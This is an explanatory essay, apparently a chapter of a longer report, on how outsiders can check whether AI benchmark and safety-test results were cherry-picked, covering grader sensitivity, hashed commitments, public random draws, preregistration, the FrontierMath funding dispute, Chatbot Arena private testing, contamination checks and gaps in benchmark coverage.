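### The same freedom in an AI test

An evaluator running an AI test chooses a sample of questions, the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts the system gets and the model that grades the answers. They usually also choose a *random seed*, a number that fixes the software's random choices so that the run can be repeated. If each of these five settings has three defensible options, the evaluator can choose among 243 set-ups.

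That is far fewer than a million, but a misleading AI test doesn't need a one-in-a-million accident. Suppose a system gives safe answers to 85% of the questions in a very large pool, the pass mark is 90%, and the developer draws 100 questions at random. The system will reach 90 by luck in about one draw out of ten, so ε is about 0.1. A developer who makes ten draws in private and reports the best has a 65% chance of a pass, or 88% with twenty draws, and could still truthfully say that the questions were a random sample.

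The number of attempts can also change a test's result. If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each independent attempt, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten attempts, the model has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Both results are correct, but the single-attempt result is weak evidence of what a persistent user could get out of the model, so a report on a capability threshold should give the number of attempts.

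Outsiders often can't see these settings, let alone count the alternatives. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic item needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these items and the developers none.

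Outsiders could also look for a convenient set-up by comparing reports from different organisations, but for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported anything. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences show that a single published score usually leaves out a lot of information, though not that anyone picked favourable settings.

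### How far scores move

Many safety tests use one language model to grade the answers of another, and the wording of the grader's instructions matters a great deal. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful material. Six models answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers under twelve different prompts, all with the same definition of harm.

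Across the twelve prompts, the share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 percentage points. Most of this came from surface wording, since prompts with the same structure and framing still differed by as much as 20.1 points. Under a hypothetical pass mark of at most 20% harmful answers, DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of the twelve prompts, so a prompt picked at random would give a pass a quarter of the time. With ε = 0.25, the formula gives a 68% chance of at least one pass in four independent tries.

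Other models' rates varied little, by 2.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.2 for MiniMax M2, and both models would pass that mark under every prompt. Changing the prompt could also change the ranking in the middle of the table, where GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places, but DeepSeek V3 stayed the least safe and MiniMax M2 was nearly always the safest. Harmful-answer rates varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, and not at all for harassment requests. The large overall spread therefore comes mostly from disagreement about copyright, and it doesn't show that tests for weapons knowledge are equally unstable.

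Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the grader's, so the study can't show which of the twelve prompts was best. A developer who used the most lenient prompt might have been using the best one.

Even an unchanged set-up can give different results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a grader picks the better of two models' answers to each of 500 prompts. Yorke kept the answers fixed and varied only the grading. The grader was GPT-4.1 except where the table lists another.

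| What changed | Change in overall score (0–100 scale) | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain rerun) | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Instructions put accuracy first | down 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Grader gave a verdict without reasoning | down 4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader | 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader | down 4.0 | 35.0% |

The third change also removed several other instructions, and the last two rows come from an earlier experiment with one run for each grader.

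A fifth of the verdicts changed when the test was rerun with the same settings, but the overall score barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts shifted towards one model and 49 towards the other. That noise may be tolerable when comparing two models, but not on a crowded leaderboard. Three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models, so a developer who ran the test three times and published the best result would gain four places without changing any settings.

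Some settings seem to matter less. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports that scores varied only slightly when part of its test was repeated with five random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.044. Changing the grading model, though, reversed the order of two of the four systems under one prompting method. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing a grader's temperature moved its agreement with the reference answers by at most 0.6 points, while replacing a structured scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered it by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The effect of that replacement could differ in size and even direction with another pair of grader and system.

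An outsider checking where a score might have been adjusted should therefore look first at the grader and its instructions. Seeds matter less, unless the result is close to the pass mark. Better still, the developer can report results for several set-ups. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible ones in advance, running each twice and publishing all the results. If the system passes under every set-up, it hardly matters which one the developer preferred.

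### Commitments to a hidden test

When the questions have to stay secret, the keeper of a test can still publish a *commitment*, a fingerprint of the hidden file that later proves nobody changed it. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about the file's contents, and *binding*, so that its owner can't later match it to different contents.

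The keeper of a test can commit to its contents without revealing them by adding a long random string to the file, computing a hash with a function such as SHA-256 and publishing the hash. The random string stops outsiders from confirming a guess at a short question by hashing it. After retiring the test, the keeper publishes the file and the string so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

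A match between the file and its published hash proves that the keeper had the same file when the hash appeared, provided that someone else recorded the date. This rules out swapping hard questions for easy ones after the first results came in. It doesn't show whether the questions were good, who wrote them, or whether there was only one file. A keeper could publish hashes of ten versions, perhaps under different names, and later release only the most convenient one.

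AI researchers already use hashes to identify the exact files they cite as evidence. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) ties each verdict in its survey of software packages to a version, a file path and a SHA-256 hash, and includes a script that rechecks the quoted passages. Its replication files let a reader recalculate all 1,642 scores in its experiment. But the hashes in the survey identify software that others can obtain. Readers can use them to confirm that they have the right files, which is easier than showing that a secret test stayed the same.

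*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that verifiers grade blind, commit to their scores on a blockchain and reveal them afterwards. In the pilot study, grading models changed their scores on some tasks once the blinding was removed, which is a good argument for grading blind. The scheme is still a proposal, and no AI safety test is known to have published a commitment to its hidden questions and later opened it for the public to check.

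### Public draws

A commitment fixes the whole set of questions without showing outsiders any of them. If the keeper chooses which questions to reveal as a sample, they have every reason to pick the best ones. Other fields solved this problem long ago by fixing the list first, then drawing the sample with randomness that nobody involved controls.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes several examples of public random selection. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has a public procedure for picking members of its nominating committee at random. It publishes the pool of candidates and names the public sources of randomness before their values exist. Some election audits fix a list of the ballots, then draw a sample using a public seed, which officials can generate by rolling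 dice. NIST runs a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule, and suggests using it for audits.

The authors' own protocol, NoCherry, adapts this to private AI benchmarks.

1. The keeper makes a separate commitment to every question, signs the list and sends it to several independent servers.
2. Each server records when the list arrived, and rejects it if the random number that will decide the draw is already available or about to appear.
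3. A beacon run by a network of organisations publishes a new number every three seconds. The number from a round fixed in advance determines which questions the keeper must reveal.
4. The keeper reveals them, and anyone can recompute the selection and check each question against its commitment. A missing question counts as a failure.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its keeper must reveal 100 of them, chosen at random. If 50 of the 1,000 are faulty, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one faulty question. The chance falls to about 65% if ten are faulty and 10% if only one is. Random checks are therefore likely to expose widespread faults but can easily miss a few, and someone still has to recognise that a revealed question is faulty.

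Repeated draws are the main danger. With ten faulty questions, the keeper escapes detection 35% of the time with a single draw, and 88% of the time if they can make five draws and publish only the best one. The 88% comes from the design-freedom formula with ε = 0.35 and N = 5. NoCherry deals with repeated draws by having the auditor agree on a name for the test beforehand. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, so an auditor who is willing to accept any name gets no protection. The auditor asks the servers afterwards what they registered.

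When all the checks succeed, they prove that the revealed questions are exactly the ones the draw selected from the committed list. This holds as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and too few of the beacon's operators collude to be able to predict its output. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) warns that when a beacon builds its output from its operators' own contributions, as is common, the operators can choose the result if all of them are corrupt. It proposes using financial market data instead.

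Drawing samples from the committed list can't prove that the list was the right one. Whoever keeps the list might leave out the hardest subject, and every sample would still look fine. Election auditors have the same problem, so they check separately that the pile of ballots is complete.

Current AI models are bad at picking random samples. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told agents to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. Four models chose review in 78 of 2,304 answers, and all 78 matched a simple rule about the request's identifier, such as a request number divisible by 100. The researchers had designed the identifiers to expose such rules, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents follow them in ordinary use. When requests had no identifier, the models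 never chose one for review.

NoCherry has working code, but nobody had deployed the current version in production when the paper appeared in November 2026. Its developers plan to use it in a video benchmark for which independent institutions hold private test cases. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), which Wolff co-wrote, was the source of the idea. It proposes a prototype called PeerBench and supervised tests with secret, regularly renewed questions. No AI safety test is known to have used a public draw to choose its questions or the sample shown to outsiders.

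### Plans registered in advance

Commitments and random draws limit researchers' freedom to choose the test questions. Researchers can limit their freedom over prompts, attempts and grading through *preregistration*, a practice from medicine and psychology. They publish a dated plan before collecting any data, so that readers can later compare it with what the researchers did.

Preregistering a test of an AI model doesn't show that its set-up was chosen fairly, because someone can run the model hundreds of times in an afternoon, find the set-up that gives the desired answer and then register it as if it were their first idea. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompt on that model beforehand.

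They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models looked for AI-written text in scientific peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was zero. In the other, models compared pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should have been the later day about half the time. The researchers tried eleven set-ups on 20 models and counted a result as a false finding if it was at least three percentage points above the right answer. When a set-up gave a false finding with one model, it did not give one with the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

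They also followed their own advice and, on 25 March 2026, registered the data, the set-ups, the thresholds and the rule for choosing future models. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them failed to do so again on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release. Seven is a small sample, and in the larger test roughly a quarter of the tuned set-ups still worked on the next model, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

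An AI test with a pass mark can be registered too. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its exact prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts in a public version history before producing any data. If the researchers later found a flaw in a criterion, they left the original file unchanged. Such a history shows ordinary edits, but a repository's owner can usually rewrite it, so the lock is stronger if somebody else keeps a copy.

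A useful plan has to be specific. The checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) includes the exact model version, how much scores vary when nothing changes, and an upper limit on the number of requests. It also covers whether one result means a single answer or a combination of several, with a rule for ties. That last item would settle the number of attempts before anyone saw how many the model needed. The study was preregistered and reported that its own measurements were unreliable. Without a public plan, researchers might have been tempted not to publish that result.

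Registering a plan proves that it was written by a certain date and lets outsiders spot later changes. It doesn't show how many trial runs came first, and it doesn't improve a bad test. Waiting for the next model works better for researchers who use AI as a measuring tool than for a developer, who has access to its own model before anyone else. A developer could instead register its plan before training the model, or name in the plan a future grading model that it doesn't control. No AI developer is known to have registered a complete plan of this kind, with prompts, attempts and grader all fixed, before a safety test used to decide whether to release a model.

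## Checking where the test questions came from and who saw them

A public draw can show that a sample of questions was picked fairly from a list, but not who made the list. To check a test's *provenance*, meaning its documented origin, an outsider can ask who wrote the questions, who paid for them, who chose which to keep, who saw them before the test and who is allowed to drop or replace them later.

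The people who write the test questions often also decide what counts as a right answer, and in safety testing that is hard to decide. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful. The contract may give the funder ownership, early access or a say over publicity, so an outsider needs to know the contract's terms as well as the funder's name.

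The selection of questions can distort a test even if every question is good. *Benchmarking is Broken* gives the example of two equally able models that each solve half of a large pool of questions. If the test includes only questions that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. Humanity's Last Exam has a milder form of this problem, according to the paper, because its organisers kept questions that five models had all failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any later model. Safety benchmarks often leave out questions on which human raters disagree, according to a review of 210 benchmarks cited by Li and colleagues. This makes the scoring more consistent, but the disputed cases may be the ones that matter most.

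People who see the questions early can train a model on them or use them to choose which version to release. The test's maintainers can remove a question because it is broken or because a favoured system fails it. Li and colleagues found no settled norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark, so outsiders have to rely on dated versions of the test and the stated reasons for changes, where these exist.

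### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures capability, not safety, but a dispute over its funding left an unusually full public record.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the FrontierMath benchmark on 8 November. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on its problems, which were all new and unpublished, and none of the six models tested solved more than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). That same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

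In January 2025 a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided emailing problems to keep the questions confidential. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that keeping quiet had been a mistake. He said that until around the launch of o3, the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to much of the data. He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

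Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then made the main terms public. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it shortly before o3 appeared.

| Question | Answer for the original 300 problems | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote them? | Mathematicians working with Epoch AI | November 2024 |
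| Who paid? | OpenAI, after a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman | OpenAI's support in December 2024, the commission in January 2025 |
| Who chose them? | Epoch AI, with expert reviewers | November 2024 |
| Who saw them early? | OpenAI, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing | January 2025 |
| Who controls them now? | Epoch AI runs and corrects the test, but OpenAI owns the problems and must agree in writing before anyone else gets them | January 2025 |

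The 50 withheld solutions were supposed to let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that this set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that it was still in development. So when OpenAI announced o3's 25% score, nobody could check whether o3 did better on problems whose solutions the company had seen. Glazer believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it yet. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all".

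Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's own score could have innocent explanations. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, notes that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and may have run a different subset of the problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290).

Later models provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, a harder set of 48 private problems, it solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once,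 and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the 20 OpenAI hadn't seen.

These comparisons give no clear sign that access raised OpenAI's scores, but they could miss a moderate effect. Because the smaller group has only 53 problems, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points on the main set could plausibly be due to chance. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, so only the Tier 4 comparison involves questions it had never been given.

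Commenters on LessWrong raised a subtler worry, that OpenAI could use the problems to test dozens of experimental models and keep the training methods that worked best. If those methods improved mathematical ability in general, scores would rise on both groups of problems, and comparing them would not reveal what OpenAI had done. OpenAI would still have a development tool that its competitors lacked.

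Branford and Kraft write that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which seems too strong given the later results. Hiding the contract gave people good reason to distrust the December score until someone checked it, and it misled contributors about who would see their work. It is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or asked for easy ones.

Epoch AI promised better disclosure and has shown signs of providing it. On its results page, it states that xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4, that Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement, and that it publishes results however the model performs.

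### Errors that stayed hidden

The problems also contained far more mistakes than first estimated. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues had a random subsample reviewed a second time and estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which is 42% of the original 350.

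According to Epoch AI posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose after the corrections while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore made models look weaker than they were. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same kind of error could keep a model's score below a capability threshold.

These errors survived for 19 months partly because so few people could read the questions. One outsider who looked at the first public sample problem found a formula that made no sense, and *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that apparently nobody had pointed it out before. The problem's author confirmed the mistake. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the errors. Self-interest doesn't explain them either, since OpenAI had most of the problems and would have gained from higher scores.

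Epoch AI publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can examine smaller decisions too. In January 2026 it fixed the wording of a Tier 4 problem and reran it only for models that had scored above 10% on that tier. This saved money, but weaker models could not gain a point from the fix. Readers who know the rule can judge how much it matters, and in this case it matters very little.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

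Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by user votes. Users type in their own prompts, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed list of questions that could leak. But LMArena, the company that runs it, decides which models appear, how often, and which results become public.

In April 2025 Singh, Nan and colleagues examined these decisions in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about two million comparisons and 243 models. They found that a few large developers privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

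The best of several scores tends to be too high, as with repeated random draws of questions. The researchers showed this by entering two identical copies of one small model, which scored 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them. A developer could have withdrawn the lower score and kept the higher one. When the versions really differ, some of the advantage is legitimate because the developer may have found a better model, but only if the public gets the version that was tested. Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned to please voters, and differed from the model that people could download.

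Access to the data was also unequal. The study estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. This was partly because LMArena showed some models more often than others and stopped showing many without announcing it. The researchers counted 205 such models, while the official list of retired models had 47.

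To test whether the data helped, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with none of the data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the mixture. This relative gain of 112% became the study's most quoted number. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI grader, so the result doesn't measure any gain on the live site. The objection is fair, but the experiment still makes a smaller gain there plausible.

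LMArena also said that the study contained factual errors, that its own policy on testing before release had been public for over a year, and that any developer could submit models. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models because nobody else could check those scores, but it was open to changing how often it showed each model. Earlier that month, it had tightened its policies because of Llama 4, saying that Meta should have made clear that its entry was a customised version.

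Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and would benefit from the changes they proposed. Their strongest evidence doesn't depend on trusting them, because LMArena never denied that private testing took place. Outsiders didn't know how many versions were behind each published score. With that number, they could have judged how far to discount the score.

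### What contamination checks can detect

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are online. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer to a question it couldn't otherwise solve. It might also refuse the exact harmful requests in a safety test but comply with similar ones.

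The most direct check is to search the training data for strings of words from the test. This search finds exact copies well but tends to miss paraphrases and translations. It also requires the training data, which leading developers rarely publish. They may not even say where it came from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gave OpenAI no credit for disclosing which of its products supply user data for training. An outsider who sends secret questions to a model through such a product can't be sure what happens to them.

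Another method, which requires access only to the model, is to hide part of a published question and ask the model to fill it in. *Benchmarking is Broken* cites a study in which GPT-4 supplied the hidden answer 57% of the time, well above chance, on questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. An exact match on arbitrary wording is good evidence that the model has seen the question, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

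Researchers can also write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, then compare models' scores on the two sets. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a popular test of school arithmetic. Some model families scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, while many leading models showed little difference. The method doesn't require access to the training data. But a drop may also mean that the new questions are harder, and a model trained on many imitations of the test may do well on both sets.

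*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced Epoch AI's newest mathematics test, a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Anyone can read the problems, but there were no answers to leak when the test began, and software checks the proofs. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, all after the latest training cutoff of any model that Epoch AI had tested. None of those models should therefore have trained on the solutions, provided that developers reported their cutoffs correctly. This approach wouldn't work for most safety tests, because the right behaviour is known in advance and no software can prove that an answer is safe.

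None of these checks can reliably detect a developer that uses test questions only to choose between finished versions of its model, because the questions never enter the training data. Detecting this requires records of who had access to the questions and how many versions they tried. The checks also don't cover answers found during the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 FrontierMath problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about. FrontierMath allows web searches, so this broke no rule, but the problem required less original work than intended.

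For dangerous capabilities, contamination usually works against the developer, because a model that has memorised the answers to a weapons-knowledge test looks more dangerous than it is. A developer might instead remove the relevant material from the training data, which could be a real safeguard or could only lower the score on that test. Searching for copied questions would not show which, but testing the model with new questions on the same subject might.

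### Open questions or open procedures

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Esposito and Zhang try to resolve this conflict by separating openness about the questions from openness about the procedure. The procedure includes how experts write and choose the questions, who those experts are, who governs the benchmark and how it is checked for contamination.

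In their model, B_t is a benchmark's validity in period t, or how well it separates better systems from worse ones. Validity in the next period is

B_{t+1} = [1 − δ(c_t, z_t)] B_t + A(H_t, I_t, a_t)

The function δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses each period. It grows as AI systems become more capable (c_t) and as the questions become more exposed (z_t). A is the validity that the benchmark regains through renewal, which increases with access to top experts (H_t), investment (I_t) and accountability (a_t). Publishing the questions lowers validity by raising z_t, while publishing the procedure increases validity by raising a_t. The paper concludes that a good benchmark keeps its current questions secret and its procedures open.

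The recommendation is sensible, but the model doesn't provide evidence for it. Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing test items only increases exposure and that publishing procedures only increases accountability. The opposite effects of the two kinds of openness follow directly from those assumptions.

FrontierMath suggests that publishing test questions can also improve a benchmark, because readers can find errors in them. Suppose a benchmark has a validity of 100 and gains 15 through renewal in each period. If it loses 10% when secret and 30% when public, it ends the period at 105 or 85, so secrecy is better. But if public readers find mistakes whose correction adds 25, the public version ends at 110. These numbers are invented, and which effect is larger will vary from test to test. Openness about procedure can also have a drawback, because a detailed description of the topics and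 question formats helps developers prepare for the test.

### Secret now, public later

Benchmarks can get some of both benefits by publishing questions once they are no longer needed for testing. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a platform, PeerBench, built around this idea.

1. A contributor writes a set of questions with a scoring program and registers a commitment to both.
2. All registered models answer the questions once.
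3. At least three reviewers see small random portions of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The ratings and the contributor's reputation determine how much the test counts towards each model's score.
5. When the test retires, the platform publishes the questions, the models' answers, the scores and the reviews, and never uses the test for scoring again.

Outsiders could then check every question, though only after a delay. If they found that a contributor had favoured one company, they could discount that contributor's other tests. The platform would also require contributors and reviewers to put down a deposit, which they could lose for misconduct.

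Under the proposed rules, a contributor with a high reputation could gain influence even from a poorly rated test. A test's weight is 0.7 times its quality rating plus 0.3 times the contributor's reputation score of up to 2, with a minimum of zero. If reviewers rated a test at −0.5 and its contributor had the highest reputation score, its weight would be −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25. The paper describes the formula as open to change. The rules also give a reviewer who alone notices a subtle bias a reason to stay quiet, because reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus and can see one another's ratings.

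The paper notes that a developer whose model has answered a secret question may have a record of it, and could use that record to train its next model. To prevent this, all models would have to take a new test at the same time, and the test would have to be retired afterwards. That requires a constant supply of good questions and makes developers wait. PeerBench's prototype favours immediate testing, so a new model's first score is only preliminary. The score becomes fairer as the platform retires questions that the model's developer may have seen.

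A simpler option is to have a public practice set and a secret final set, as online data-science competitions do. Outsiders can use the practice questions to judge the style and quality of the test, provided that both sets were made the same way. *Benchmarking is Broken* also proposes publishing statistics on the topics and difficulty of the secret questions, and having a board with rotating members from several institutions.

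Ownership can make it harder to publish old test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so keeping those problems secret no longer does much to help distinguish the best models. Publishing them would let mathematicians check the corrected versions and study what the models had solved. But Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to publish the problems OpenAI owns, and only twelve FrontierMath problems are public. A benchmark's contract should therefore specify, before anyone writes the questions, how they will be released once they are retired.

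### What the documentation should contain

When companies use benchmark results to show that they comply with regulation, Esposito and Zhang want them to disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has checked for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and how they were paid, and when the benchmark last changed substantially.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards are a broader template. The researchers extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and grouped them by stage of a test's life cycle.

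| Stage | What the documentation should cover |
|---|---|
| Design | The test's purpose, what it measures, how its questions were developed and why the results are valid |
| Before the test | The scoring rules, any held-back questions, pilot runs, and precautions against contamination and gaming |
| During the test | The settings, the logs and any changes made along the way |
| Afterwards | Who can get the data, who maintains the test and how others may use it |
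| Publication | The results, the process behind them and what others need to repeat the work |

The online version of the cards covers only part of this list. It leaves out decisions that seldom leave a public trace, such as pilot runs and changes of plan during a test, and relies on preregistration and similar methods to record them. It labels each result as coming from the developer, an outside party or both. That label would have shown that o3's 25% was OpenAI's own result, but not who paid for the problems. It also wouldn't show how many private versions preceded a score on Chatbot Arena.

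Even the information that the cards do cover is mostly missing. Across the 635 benchmarks in the collection, the median benchmark had 10.7% of it. Software, including a language model, compiled these records from data catalogues, repositories and papers, and may have missed some details. A careful reader could probably find more, but would have to search one benchmark at a time.

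## Checking whether passing the test shows safety

Most benchmarks have too little documentation for outsiders to learn who shaped them, but outsiders can still examine the tests themselves. They can compare a test's questions with the risk that developers cite it for, look for ways a model could pass without being safe, check whether the scores only reflect general ability, and see whether some models do unexpectedly well. These checks can show that a test is weak, but not why.

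### Does the test cover the risk?

An outsider can start from the claim the test is supposed to support. If a company cites a test as evidence that its model won't help anyone build a weapon, the test needs questions about weapons. The outsider lists the risks the claim covers, assigns each test question to one of them, and counts the questions for each.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by how much was already known about the risks they test for. Of these, 170 (81%) cover only risks defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts known to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers expect but don't yet fully understand. Five test for problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as failures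 on data unlike the training data. Only two could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen.

Developers can train a model to handle familiar requests, so a good score on those is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. A careful benchmark at least comes with a statement of which risks it leaves out, and 72 of the 210 benchmarks had one. An outsider can check for such a statement in a few minutes.

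Scoring can also hide how serious the failures are. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed, so a mild insult could count as much as usable instructions for an attack. Thirty-six graded harm by severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their grades.

A refusal rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table shows this calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

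| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about 800. The last column is calculated from the paper's formula and inputs. The paper prints roughly 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't follow from those inputs, possibly because the two rows were swapped. The method also assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test's, and it doesn't account for severity, even though eleven bad answers about self-harm could do more damage than thousands about sex.

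*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that developers should consider when they assess systemic risk. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted all of the benchmarks' 194,955 questions into these categories. Human experts had labelled 597 of the questions, and the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

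| Subject in the Code of Practice | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Some of the larger question counts are less reassuring than they look. Most of the questions on making up facts came from MMLU, the general knowledge test, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as making up facts. The researchers linked 844 questions (0.4%) to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Of these, 813 concerned misalignment with human intent, mostly exam questions about ethical theories, and only 31 concerned anything else.

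The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks, and developers run other tests. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general-purpose tests and left out coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety, although coding skill matters for both hacking and AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that their survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The check on the AI model's labels is also weak for rare subjects. With 17 weapons questions among nearly 195,000, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the agreement figures are little evidence of how well the model recognised them.

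Gaps in coverage usually have an innocent explanation. MMLU appeared in 2020, years before the Code existed, and its makers never offered it as a test of whether a model can evade oversight. Anyone who cites it for that purpose is at fault. A gap is more suspicious when a benchmark's makers said they would cover the risk, but they may have run out of money or failed to find experts.

### Can a system pass without being safe?

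A test can cover the right subject and still reward the wrong behavior. One easy check is to calculate the score a system would get by giving the same answer every time.

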